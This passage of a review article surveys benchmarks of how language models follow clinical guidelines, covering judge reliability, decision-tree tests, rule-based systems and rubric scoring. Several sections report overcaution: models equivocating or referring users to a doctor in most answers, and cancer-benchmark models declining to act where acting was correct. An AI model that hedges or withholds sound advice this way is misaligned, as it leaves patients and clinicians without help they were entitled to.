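The clinicians in the CPGBench study rated 1,500 of the generated conversations and found faults, mostly minor, in more than half. Tan and colleagues argue that these faults do not affect the benchmark, because the recommendation is still in the conversation and the faults are not in the part the model receives for the adherence test. But one kind of fault was an incomplete history, and the history usually comes before the point where the conversation is cut off, so some conversations may stop before the simulated doctor has asked everything a good model would ask.

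A second group of clinicians re-rated 300 of the conversations. The two groups gave the same score 86.6% of the time on whether it was reasonable to expect the recommendation in the next reply, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.29. Here too, nearly every item got the top score, so the figures are weak evidence that clinicians would identify the same conversations as having stopped too early.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, clinicians and postgraduate medical students scored 600 answers for each task, from eight models on 75 conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for content detection, 0.70 for adherence and 0.62 for titles. These figures exclude answers that the human graders marked as half right, which made up about 44% of the adherence sample. GPT-4o could only score answers 0 or 1, and it failed 57% of the half-right answers in that sample.

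Passing every half-right answer would have raised the adherence rate in the sample by about 25 percentage points, and failing every one would have lowered it by about 19. GPT-5's 63% is therefore best read as a score under one particular marking rule. The ranking of the eight models is probably more reliable than their scores, because the same judge marked all of them on the same conversations.

### Safety-critical recommendations

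The researchers used a language model to pick out recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could lead to severe harm, permanent disability or death within hours to days. One example is giving adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. The model selected 6,632 recommendations, about a fifth of the total. The researchers told it to include a recommendation if the context was unclear, and the clinicians did not check its choices.

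All eight models detected these recommendations more often than those in the full set but adhered to them less often. GPT-5's detection rose from 79.5% to 86.9%, while its adherence fell from 63.2% to 61.3%. Adherence fell by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points for the five larger models and by 4.4 to 5.1 for the three small ones.

This difference is small for the larger models. It is more troubling that adherence was no higher where mistakes are most dangerous. The format may partly explain this. Many urgent recommendations are instructions to hospital staff, for example on managing an airway, but the model receives a conversation with a patient and isn't told to act as the doctor. If it tells the patient to call an ambulance, it gives good advice but may still fail.

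### Following guidelines that did not yet exist

GPT-4o sometimes followed recommendations from guidelines published after its release on 13 May 2024. Tan and colleagues read 20 such cases and found several explanations.

New guidelines often repeat old advice. The US recommendation of a yearly flu vaccine for everyone aged six months or older appears in both the August 2024 and the 2022–2023 editions. Other advice is new to a guideline but already known in medicine. A 2025 guideline advises women who have had weight-loss surgery and are planning a pregnancy to ask their surgical unit about folic acid and other nutrients, and a 2019 consensus paper may already have contained similar guidance. Some recommendations need no special knowledge. One is that clinicians should encourage reluctant people with gambling problems to seek help, which a model may do because it has learned to be supportive.

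The last explanation was that the judge was lenient. NICE recommends the drug tebentafusp for an eye cancer. GPT-4o told the patient that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option, but didn't name the drug. The judge passed the reply because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy.

The researchers do not report how many of the 20 cases fell under each explanation, but the examples show that a good score on a recent guideline is weak evidence that a model has learned that guideline. A better test would use only recommendations that have changed and count only the new version as correct.

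### Advice on preventive care

*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) took a simpler approach. It turned all 142 recommendations on the USPSTF website in May 2025 into questions from patients. In one, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks whether he should be screened for an abdominal aortic aneurysm. Each question was a single message with all the facts the model needed, so the model did not have to wait for the right moment in a conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each answer with the official recommendation.

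Of 28 models tested in 2025, the best, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) in 67% of tests, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, in 45%. GPT-4.1 mini, used to classify the answers, labelled 98% of them as equivocating or as encouraging the user to seek more information or advice.

That 98% combines two very different kinds of answer. A model counts as equivocating if it presents both sides and refuses to choose, but it can also count as equivocating if it gives sound advice and then tells the patient to talk to a doctor. For example, one model explained the benefits of breastfeeding counselling to a pregnant woman, called the decision personal and suggested that she speak to her healthcare provider. GPT-4.1 mini classified this answer as both a match with the USPSTF's B grade and equivocation. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that models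 differ in how often they tell users to consult a professional. On mental health questions, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 63.5% of its answers and Grok 4.3 in 97.7%.

The prompt also encouraged caution by stating with each question that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". When the researchers removed that statement in a second round of tests in 2026, equivocation fell from 85% to 51%. Claude Opus 4.8's agreement rate fell from 87.8% to 80.6%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 81.3% to 87.8%, leaving the highest rate among the models unchanged. With only about 140 questions, differences of this size between two good models may be partly due to chance.

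Cautious answers fit some grades better than others. In 2026, agreement was highest for C grades (95%), where the USPSTF leaves the decision to the doctor and patient, followed by A (93%), B (84%) and D (83%). It was only 41% for I statements, where the USPSTF finds the evidence insufficient. I statements make up 58 of the 142 recommendations, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score 59%, close to the 2025 median of 57%. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from topics on which the USPSTF makes no recommendation.

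The study includes a task that does test recall. The researchers named a service and a group of patients and asked the models for the USPSTF's letter grade. GPT-5.5 gave the right grade in 94.4% of cases, compared with 81.3% agreement when it advised a patient. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 94.4% and 75.9%. The grading task gives better evidence of a gap between knowledge and advice than CPGBench's detection score, because the model has to produce the grade itself. The comparison is imperfect because a letter grade leaves no room for hedging and the model could guess it correctly.

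When the researchers showed each model its first answer and asked it to clarify or be more definite, agreement rose to 90.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 but fell slightly for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning worked better, and GPT-5.5 reached 96.0% with them.

All these figures depend on GPT-4.1 mini's ratings, which no clinician checked. The model rated every answer twice, and the main results leave out answers whose two ratings differed. The reported kappas of 0.89 and 0.94 measure agreement between the two ratings, so they would not reveal a mistake the model made both times.

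### Results from newer models

Because most guideline issuers restrict redistribution, Tan and colleagues did not release their conversations, which makes it hard for others to run CPGBench on newer models. The preventive care study suggests that newer models would score higher on CPGBench. The best agreement rate in that study rose by about 21 percentage points in a year. The rates for the three models tested in both rounds hardly changed, so the rise came from newer models and not from a change in the test.

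Google researchers report high scores for recent models on a related task. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 patient cases based on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that condenses guidelines and other evidence for clinicians. Gemini 3.8 Flash, without web search or other help, gave an acceptable plan in 83.1% of cases. The weakest model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did so in 71.6%. Less than 1% of answers contained a serious error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition. Most other failures were omissions or less suitable choices, and treatment was the hardest area.

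The 83.1% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 63.2% on CPGBench. Google's models received a written case with a clinical question, and an equivalent drug from the same class counted as correct. Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers. The grader matched physicians' ratings on 178 of 200 plans, but the researchers had used the same 200 cases to adjust the grader.

The study also includes a human baseline, which CPGBench lacks. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 of the cases, using their usual reference works but no AI, and 50.5% of their plans were acceptable. The share rose to 70.0% after they saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist care, and doctors write shorter notes than models do, so the baseline probably understates how well these doctors would do in their own clinics. In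 *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a study from Kenya, clinicians also scored below the models for alignment with guidelines, with a mean rating of 2.86 against 4.25 to 4.72. A model with an adherence score well below 100% may therefore still follow guidelines more closely than clinicians ordinarily do in writing.

Neither of these studies tests a conversation, and conversation seems to make the task harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 2,437 real exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer patients. GPT-5 lost 11% of its initial performance by the second follow-up question, and Claude Haiku lost 27.5%. A model's score on a single written case therefore probably overstates how well it would do in a long exchange with a patient.

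In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring recent models' knowledge of a recommendation separately from their use of it. They collected 1,709 recommendations that had changed between two editions of a guideline. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the new edition, so that it did not have to rely on memory, and asked it to state the current advice. The strongest of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included everything that mattered clinically in only 77.9%. The other 13 models had larger gaps between these two rates.

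A model given the right text can still give incomplete advice, which suggests that better recall alone would not bring adherence to 100%. However, full inclusion is a strict standard, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

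## Whether models can follow a guideline's decision path

Many guidelines require several decisions in a row. The NCCN, for example, sets out its cancer guidelines as branching pathways. A tumour's stage may determine which tests the patient needs, and the results then determine the treatment. A model that can reproduce every recommendation in the guideline may still follow the wrong branch.

### How a guideline becomes a tree

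Researchers represent such a guideline as a decision tree. Each node is a question about the patient, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which is a recommendation. (In a decision graph, several routes can lead to the same node.) To find a patient's recommendation, a person or program starts at the top and uses the patient's record to answer each question until it reaches a leaf.

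Here is a small invented tree, loosely based on NICE's thrombolysis recommendation:

1. Is the clot in the large veins of the pelvis and upper thigh? If no, give an anticoagulant. If yes, go to question 2.
2. Have the symptoms lasted less than 14 days? If no, give an anticoagulant. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does the patient have good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year and a low risk of bleeding? If no, give an anticoagulant. If yes, consider thrombolysis.

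For the 58-year-old man with a month of symptoms, the correct path ends at question 2 with an anticoagulant. If a model overlooks the 14-day limit and answers yes to that question, it continues to question 3. The man meets all the conditions there, so the model wrongly ends at thrombolysis.

Now suppose the same man has a high risk of bleeding. The model makes the same mistake at question 2, but question 3 leads it back to the anticoagulant. Its final answer is right, so a test that scores only the answer will miss the mistake.

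The tree also has no branch for a patient whose bleeding risk is unknown. Whoever turns it into a program must add one or choose a default, and a default of "low" could harm someone.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* traces the idea of running guidelines as code to 1990s systems such as the Arden Syntax, which applied decision rules to structured data. Most of a patient's record is prose, which language models can now read. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes one way to combine coded rules with language models. A language model compiles the guideline into a graph in advance. For each patient, a fast model then answers the question at each node, and fixed rules pick the next node.

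### MedGUIDE

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, built a multiple-choice test from NCCN decision trees. Two medical experts chose 17 common cancers and their trees, and the team dropped trees with loops or ambiguous leaves. That left 55. (The public data contain 53 distinct trees by the count in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. Perhaps no question from the other two survived the filtering.)

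GPT-4o listed every path from the top of each tree to a leaf, and people checked the list. Fourteen language models then wrote patient descriptions to fit the paths. Each question asks for the next step in the patient's care, and the options are all the leaves of the same tree. This produced 16,000 questions.

The team filtered the 16,000 questions on ten criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Six experts rated 500 questions on the five clinical criteria, such as plausibility and the accuracy of the answer. The team then trained a small model to imitate those ratings and used it to score the other 15,500. Four other language models scored the five general criteria, such as clarity. The team kept the 7,747 questions whose scores were all above 2 and averaged above 3.

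The filters may have let some easy questions through. The paper's sample question describes a man with leukaemia who has relapsed and gone into remission again. It mentions a plan to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, then asks which consolidation therapy is appropriate. The correct option is arsenic trioxide, so a model could get this right without knowing the guideline or following its decision path.

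Of the 25 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best, followed by OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o4-mini. Size helped less than one might expect. Qwen3-32B, for example, was not significantly better than Qwen3-4B. All the medical models did poorly, possibly because most were built on older general models. Models that scored well on an ordinary test of medical knowledge also tended to score well here (a rank correlation of 0.85), so MedGUIDE probably still measures knowledge to a large extent.

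Li and colleagues tried two ways of raising the scores. The first, putting the relevant tree in the prompt, clearly helped most models. Meditron-70B, a medical model, rose from 0.230 to 0.462 on a version of accuracy that gives more weight to questions with more options, but it still got more than half the test wrong. The second was to train several models further on the text of the trees, then test them without the tree in the prompt. Most gained very little, although the smaller Meditron-7B nearly doubled its low score.

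### Choosing the right pathway

In the prompt experiment, the researchers gave the model the right tree. They think this tree is easy to find, because a small classifier matched patients to trees with 98% accuracy. But each patient description came from a single tree, so it probably contained that tree's vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues found that choosing a pathway was the hardest part of their cancer benchmark, which has 1,586 items based on NCCN guidelines. In 110 items, the model must choose a pathway before doing anything else, and 64.5% of these were not solved by any of the nine models. Another 136 items require the model to move the patient to a different part of the same guideline, as when breast cancer spreads to the brain, and 77.2% of these were not solved by any model. For items about choosing between options at a single point in a pathway, the figure was only 21.7%.

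The models' caution probably explains part of this. The right response is to ask for more information in about 84% of the NCCN items and to act in the rest, nearly all of which are pathway items. Seven of the nine models chose to act in only 5% to 9% of items, so they were bound to fail many pathway items whatever they knew. GPT-5.5 acted in 27% and had the best scores on both kinds of pathway item, but those scores were only 19.1% and 14.0%.

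A faulty answer key is a less likely explanation. Two oncologists reviewed 80 of the items that no model solved and agreed that the key was wrong in only two.

### Oncologists' paths through real records

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used real patients instead of generated ones. Thirteen oncologists read the records of 121 people with non-small cell lung cancer and traced each patient's path through the NCCN tree, node by node. The records averaged about 55,000 characters. The work took more than 130 hours, which would have cost about $65,000 at the quoted rate of $500 an hour.

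The best models, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and o3, each matched the oncologist's final treatment in only 36.4% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 11.2%. GPT-5 scored 32.2% with minimal reasoning and 33.9% with high reasoning, but with 121 patients these differences could easily be due to chance. The models had particular trouble staging the tumour and judging whether the patient's past care had followed the guideline.

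Two of the oncologists independently traced the same path for only seven of 11 patients. Two of the four disagreements were about whether past care had followed the guideline, and the team removed those cases. A third came from an oncologist's staging error. Agreement on the remaining nine cases was 78%, which Unell and colleagues treat as a realistic ceiling for models. Nine cases are too few to establish a ceiling, but the models were far below 78%.

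Because expert labels are expensive, the team tested whether agreement among a model's own answers could replace them. They ran each model ten times on each patient. If agreement on the final treatment met a threshold of 0.9, the most common answer became the label. Otherwise, the model scored zero for that patient. A model's score on this test therefore mostly measures how often it gives the same answer.

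The substitute worked well for comparing models. Its ranking of the eight model settings had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from the oncologists' labels, and its scores were typically off by about 0.08. It worked less well for judging individual answers from some models. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.935 for GPT-5 at medium effort but only 0.129 for DeepSeek-R1, so agreement among DeepSeek-R1's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. A hospital that relied on self-agreement would need some expert labels to check whether its model's consistency predicts accuracy.

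Unell and colleagues also built substitute tests from generated patients. One set ranked the models slightly better than self-agreement did, with a correlation of 0.90, but its scores were typically off by 0.43. No model got more than 36.4% of the real cases right, so the generated cases were probably much easier. MedGUIDE's generated patients may also be much easier than real ones.

### Scoring the path itself

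*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEGA-CDP, which also scores the steps a model takes. The team collected 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines and left out those that consist mainly of flowcharts. GPT-5.2 turned the text of each guideline into a tree and wrote a patient case for every path, 42,353 in all. The test set has 7,458 of these cases. The model receives the full guideline with each case, so it doesn't have to recall it from memory. It then writes out its steps and its conclusion.

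A judge model scores how well each of these steps matches each step in the reference path, from 0 to 1. A method called dynamic time warping then pairs up the steps of the two paths. It has to keep them in order, but it can pair one step with several, and it looks for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. The pathway consistency cost (PCC) is the average mismatch over the pairs:

PCC = (1/K) × Σ (1 − Cₖ)

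Here K is the number of pairs and Cₖ is the match score of pair k. A PCC of 0 means the model followed the reference path exactly.

In this example, the judge scores the invented tree by giving 1 for a matching step and 0 otherwise. A model that asks about the clot's location and then about fitness and bleeding has skipped the 14-day limit. One of three pairs is a mismatch, so the PCC is 33%. Another model asks all three questions but puts the 14-day limit last. The order doesn't affect the advice, because the patient has to meet every condition, yet the PCC is at least 50%. The measure can therefore penalise a harmless change of order more than a dangerous omission.

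Two people compared 200 pairs of model-written paths with the reference, and their choice of the closer path matched the PCC 90% of the time. They judged only closeness to the reference, not whether a departure from it could harm a patient.

GPT-5.4 followed the reference paths most closely of the 16 models, with a PCC of 28.4%, but reached only 63.1% of the correct conclusions. Qwen3-235B reached the most correct conclusions (75.8%), with a PCC of 41.2%. It may have reached some of them by a wrong route, like the one for the man with a high bleeding risk, but for others it may just have taken the steps in a different order.

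In a second version of the test, the model starts without the full case and has to ask a simulated patient questions, one at a time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached the right conclusion in 45.4% of cases in this version, down from 75.4% with the full case.

### Leaving the decision to fixed rules

If models can read a patient's record but choose the wrong branches of the decision tree, a program could choose the branches instead. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, from October 2026, tests such a system, called MedDEx. A language model first reads the record and fills in a value for each condition in the guideline, such as "surgery completed: yes". Ordinary code then uses these values to follow the tree to a leaf, and the model writes the answer using only the part of the guideline that the code selected. The same values always lead to the same leaf, and a clinician can check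 each step.

The researchers compared MedDEx with a single call to the same model and with a system that retrieved guideline passages. The results are percentages.

| Method | MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | MedGUIDE, Llama-3.1-8B | MEGA-CDP, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Retrieved guideline text | 51.7 | 76.0 | 54.8 | 67.4 |
| MedDEx | 69.7 | 96.3 | 69.3 | 92.2 |

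On MEGA-CDP, fixed rules raised the score for conclusions from 83.2% to 96.3% with Qwen3-8B. The 83.2% seems to be an average of a judge's graded scores. The share of cases the model got right is lower, and Chen and colleagues report it as 60.9% on the same cases.

The gain on MedGUIDE was less than one percentage point with Qwen3-8B. MedGUIDE's rules often leave several options open, and the model still has to choose between them. Retrieval did worse than a single model call on both tests. On MEGA-CDP, each case comes with its guideline, so retrieval may have replaced a complete text with fragments.

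The MEGA-CDP result needs some caution because the researchers compiled MedDEx's rules from the same trees that supply the correct answers. If GPT-5.2 misread a guideline when it drew a tree, MedDEx would repeat the error and still be marked correct. The 96.3% score shows that a small model can read these cases well enough for code to follow a given tree, but it doesn't show that the tree matches the guideline.

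LungCURE is a harder test. It uses the real records of 1,000 lung cancer patients, in Chinese and English, and compares the model's plan with the doctor's own. The model must also work out the cancer's stage from the size and spread of the tumour (T), the affected lymph nodes (N) and any distant spread (M). The best method, MedDEx, got all three right in at most 31.9% of cases.

One experiment on lung cancer cases tested deciding separately from reading by giving the model and the code the correct stage and the same patient facts. Each had to choose one of nine treatment situations. The code agreed with the doctor's plan in 79.9% of cases. The model agreed in 38.3% when its prompt only listed the situations, and in 59.5% when the prompt also included the guideline's entry rules. Asking it to reason step by step did not raise this further. When only the broader group of situations had to be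 correct, step-by-step reasoning matched the code at 94.2%, so most of its errors were between situations in the same group.

Code can't correct a model's misreading of the patient record. When the researchers replaced the structured patient facts with a free-text summary and let the model judge the stage, the code's agreement with the doctors' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. MedDEx also fills some gaps in the record with default values, and the researchers did not test a version that stops when a fact is missing.

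All these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are tiny by current standards. Larger models might make fewer mistakes in following the path and gain less from fixed rules. But Chen and colleagues' results suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-5.4 was only about two points more accurate than Qwen3-8B on MEGA-CDP.

### Training the rules into the model

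*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also turned guidelines into code, but used the code to train a model. Language models extracted recommendations from 841 US guidelines and converted them into 2,793 small programs. The team ran the programs on invented patients to produce about 10,000 questions with answers.

Half of the questions describe a patient and ask what the guideline advises. The other half change one fact and hide another. Suppose the program has advised considering thrombolysis for a man with five days of symptoms, and the question doesn't give his bleeding risk. The model should infer that the risk is low, since the advice would otherwise have been different. It must then give the advice that would apply if his symptoms had lasted a month.

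The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers to both kinds of question. They then had it practise on the ordinary questions and rewarded it when its final answer matched the program's. Its average score on four medical tests rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. Retrieving guideline text for the untrained model added 0.8 points, and training on raw guideline text lowered the average by 4.8 points. These four tests mostly measure diagnosis and general medical reasoning, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the model got better at following guidelines.

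A smaller experiment tested that directly, using guidelines that were not in the training data. The model received the relevant passage and a description of a patient, then two altered versions of the description, only one of which had a change that should affect the advice. Over 300 cases, training raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.3%. Where the advice should have changed, the trained model got both the original and the altered case right in 51 of 100 pairs, compared with 35 before training.

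Two judge models also checked whether the written reasoning used the right facts and rule to reach the right advice. It did in about 59% to 60% of cases, so some correct answers again rested on faulty reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the answer key, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

### Who keeps the rules current

Shen and colleagues tested their system on different cases from the MedDEx researchers, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better. For a guideline with clear criteria, fixed rules look safer. Even after training and with the guideline passage provided, MedGuideX gave the wrong advice in nearly a third of cases, and no one can inspect the model to see which version of a rule it learned. Training has the advantage where no one has written a decision tree or where a patient doesn't fit the existing one.

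Fixed rules are also easier to update. If NICE changed its limit for thrombolysis from 14 days to 21, a programmer could edit one line and rerun the tests. The developers of a trained model would have to generate new questions, retrain it and check that the old limit no longer affected its answers. Training data can also be out of date from the start. Shen and colleagues kept the newest of any duplicate guidelines, but even the newest copy in a collection may be out of date, and they illustrate their method with a diabetes guideline from 2010.

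But someone has to update the rules each time a guideline changes, and neither team says who would do this after the study. Two AI coding assistants wrote MedDEx's rules, and the researchers reviewed them but state that their review was not independent clinical validation. Automation could help, since Zhang and colleagues can regenerate their benchmark when the NCCN publishes a new edition. The oncologists who audited its unsolved items could trace 95% of the answers to the right place in the guideline. That is good enough for a benchmark, but rules that choose treatments would need a clinician to check every change. The bodies that write the guidelines are best placed to do this, because they know what each condition means and when it has changed.

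## Scoring free-text answers with criteria tied to guideline passages

A decision tree has a limited number of leaves, so a program can check whether a model reached the right one. But a doctor who asks a model about a patient usually gets several paragraphs back, and they may be only partly right. Researchers often grade such answers with a rubric, a list of points that an answer should make or avoid. Some researchers also record the guideline passage that justifies each point.

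### What multiple choice and word overlap miss

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model may recognise an answer it could not have produced. *ROUNDS* (2026) compared models' diagnoses with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with the options and 57.0% without. One small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 79% to 25% on one of the five question sets. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which performance dropped by 39% when the options were removed.

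The format seems to matter less for comparing models. *AnesSuite* (2025), a set of tests in anaesthesia, turned some of its multiple-choice items into open questions, and scores on the two versions correlated strongly. Multiple choice can therefore rank models fairly well while overstating how each would do without the options.

A simple way to score open answers is to count the words they share with a reference answer, as ROUGE-1 does. Suppose the reference is "Consider thrombolysis if symptoms have lasted less than 14 days and bleeding risk is low". An answer that changes "less" to "more" shares 14 of the 15 words but is dangerously wrong. "Clot-dissolving treatment through a catheter is an option within the first two weeks for someone unlikely to bleed" is a fair paraphrase but shares only the word "is" with the reference.

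The same thing happens with real medical text. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that overlap measures often penalised harmless differences in wording in medical reports. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a general-purpose model's scores on a related measure, ROUGE-L, mostly reflected the wrong content. The scores had a correlation of 0.49 with how well the model reproduced facts that had no identifiable basis in the patient's record, but only 0.10 with how well it reproduced facts that did.

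### Splitting the answer into criteria

A rubric avoids both problems because the grader checks the meaning of each point separately. Here is an invented rubric, based on NICE's guideline NG158, for the 58-year-old man with a pelvic clot and a month of symptoms.

| Criterion | Points | Source passage | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that he does not meet NICE's criteria for thrombolysis | 4 | Recommendation 1.6.1 (2012) | Met |
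| Gives the 14-day limit as the reason | 2 | Recommendation 1.6.1 (2012) | Met |
| Recommends an anticoagulant | 2 | Section on anticoagulation (2020) | Met |
| Says that he should take it for at least three months | 2 | Section on anticoagulation (2020) | Not met |
| *Safety error:* presents thrombolysis as the treatment NICE advises for him | −5 | Recommendation 1.6.1 (2012) | Absent |

The sample answer reads:

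> He falls outside the criteria for catheter-directed thrombolysis, because his symptoms have lasted a month and the limit is 14 days. NICE advises against the treatment after that. Start apixaban today.

The answer earns 8 of the 10 points despite its false claim that NICE advises against thrombolysis after 14 days. The rubric has no criterion for that mistake, so the answer loses no points for it. Rubric writers can penalise only the errors they expect, and they cannot list every false statement a model might make.

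The overall score also depends on how the criteria are weighted. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria for each of its 2,500 Chinese cases. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. With equal weights, an answer can therefore make up for missing clinical content by meeting the general criteria.

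They addressed this with a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria scores zero, and one that meets *s* criteria, where *s* is ten or more, scores (*s* − 9)/21. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9% on this scale. Most of that gap comes from the formula itself, since a model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case would always reach the threshold and still score about 32%. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute such gaps to answers that pick up scattered points without covering enough of the case.

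### How Med Evidence Bench links criteria to sources

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present Med Evidence Bench in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. The benchmark, from November 2026, has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. It goes further than noting sources beside a rubric by linking each criterion that makes a medical claim to the exact source passage it is based on.

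| Level | Items | Criteria | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline |
| Standardised cases | 852 | 3,100 | A stated clinical question and the facts needed to answer it |
| Real laboratory records | 365 | 2,992 | A patient's full laboratory report, with limited background and no stated problem |

The third level is meant to be closest to practice. Its prompts are about seven times as long as those for the standardised cases and include irrelevant results, so the model must first identify the problem.

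Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals built the rubrics. Each criterion covers one behaviour and is weighted by its clinical importance and the harm an error could cause. The wording keeps the source's degree of certainty, so a finding that is "suggestive of" a disease does not become "diagnostic of" it.

The source for each claim is a versioned record containing the document's issuer, year and version, the relevant passage and, where they apply, details such as the patient group, units and threshold. The records come from a collection of about 40,000 documents. Current guidelines have priority, but the collection also includes consensus statements and textbooks, so not every criterion is based on a guideline.

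Physicians and an audit program then checked the rubrics in a loop:

1. Physicians submitted a case with its criteria and the evidence for them.
2. The program, built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, split the material into separate claims, searched the collection and compared the passages with the patient's details. It also checked calculations, units and thresholds.
3. It marked each criterion as verified, short of evidence, or based on evidence that did not apply to the patient.
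4. Physicians reviewed the findings, revised the material and resubmitted it until every criterion had a complete and applicable source. Independent experts settled conflicts between guidelines.

The most useful check is whether the evidence applies to the patient. A rubric that awarded points for offering thrombolysis to the man with a month of symptoms could cite a genuine NICE recommendation, so checking only that the citation exists would miss the error. Comparing the passage with the patient's details should reveal it, because the recommendation has a 14-day limit on symptom duration.

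### The Evidence Trace Score

The main measure is the Evidence Trace Score (ETS), the points a model earns divided by the points available. An item scores zero if the answer contains a safety-critical error, such as altering a laboratory value, misusing a threshold or treating an untested value as measured.

ETS = Σ (points earned on items without a safety error) / Σ (points available on all items)

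Suppose a model answers three ten-point items and earns 6, 8 and 9 points, but the third answer contains a safety error. The safety rule reduces that answer's 9 points to zero but still counts its ten possible points, so the score is 14/30, or 0.47, instead of the 23/30, or 0.77, it would otherwise be.

Other benchmarks subtract points instead. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's test based on health conversations, carry between −10 and 10 points, and a single conversation can score below zero. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) also subtracts points, but its scores stop at zero. An answer there loses six points for one fabricated citation, more than the five it earns for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. If the safety error in the example carried a five-point deduction,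 the three answers would average 0.60 under either scheme.

Under the ETS, any safety error removes all the points for an item, whatever the size of the penalty, although a separate safety score does use the weights. The ETS rule is sensible when the error would make the whole answer dangerous, but it also means that a good answer can lose all its points if the grader makes one mistaken judgement about safety.

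### Results for ten models

The ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on guideline knowledge, so even the weakest answered 311 of the 319 questions correctly. They scored 0.292 to 0.658 on the standardised cases and 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory records. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, did best on the standardised cases. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with citations, did best on the laboratory records, but the researchers had to test it through its website, under different conditions from the others.

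Zhao and colleagues conclude that models recalled guidelines almost perfectly but made limited use of evidence for individual patients. The real contrast is probably smaller than the difference in scores, because the first level is multiple choice, the other two are free text, and the three levels don't test the same recommendations. Some of the drop may come from the change of format, as in *ROUNDS*.

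For the laboratory records, the researchers also scored each stage of the answer. One of their cases concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease, and the table shows roughly what each stage involves for such a patient.

| Stage | What the answer should do | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the information | Pick out the relevant abnormal results | 0.77 | 0.58–0.88 |
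| Calculate | Work out FIB-4, an index of scarring based on age and blood tests | 0.39 | 0.19–0.62 |
| Match evidence | State the rule for interpreting the index and name its source | 0.17 | 0.09–0.34 |
| Apply evidence | Use the rule to judge the patient's risk | 0.37 | 0.21–0.70 |
| Recommend | Propose suitable next steps, such as further tests | 0.16 | 0.08–0.25 |

The calculation score is probably low because models must identify a useful index to derive from the report, and the prompt doesn't mention one. Arithmetic errors probably explain little of it.

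A sixth stage records whether the answer avoided the safety errors that the physicians had listed. The mean score was 0.955, so these errors were uncommon, but the score does not cover any other errors.

No doctors took Med Evidence Bench, so it is unclear how low these scores really are. In ClinConsensus, physicians wrote answers to 285 cases and other physicians graded them. The answers met 34% of the criteria on average, which is where the threshold of ten out of 30 comes from. The 11 models met 39.6% to 52.1%, even though their grader was stricter. Doctors may leave out points that seem obvious to them, and Zheng and colleagues had removed cases that models found easy. Still, a doctor could well score below 0.5 on Med Evidence Bench.

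### Whether the prompt asked for a source

To earn the points for matching evidence, an answer had to state the rule and name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. The prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion by the right rule and still lose the points for not naming the source. The mean score of 0.17 therefore does not necessarily mean that models rarely know which rule applies.

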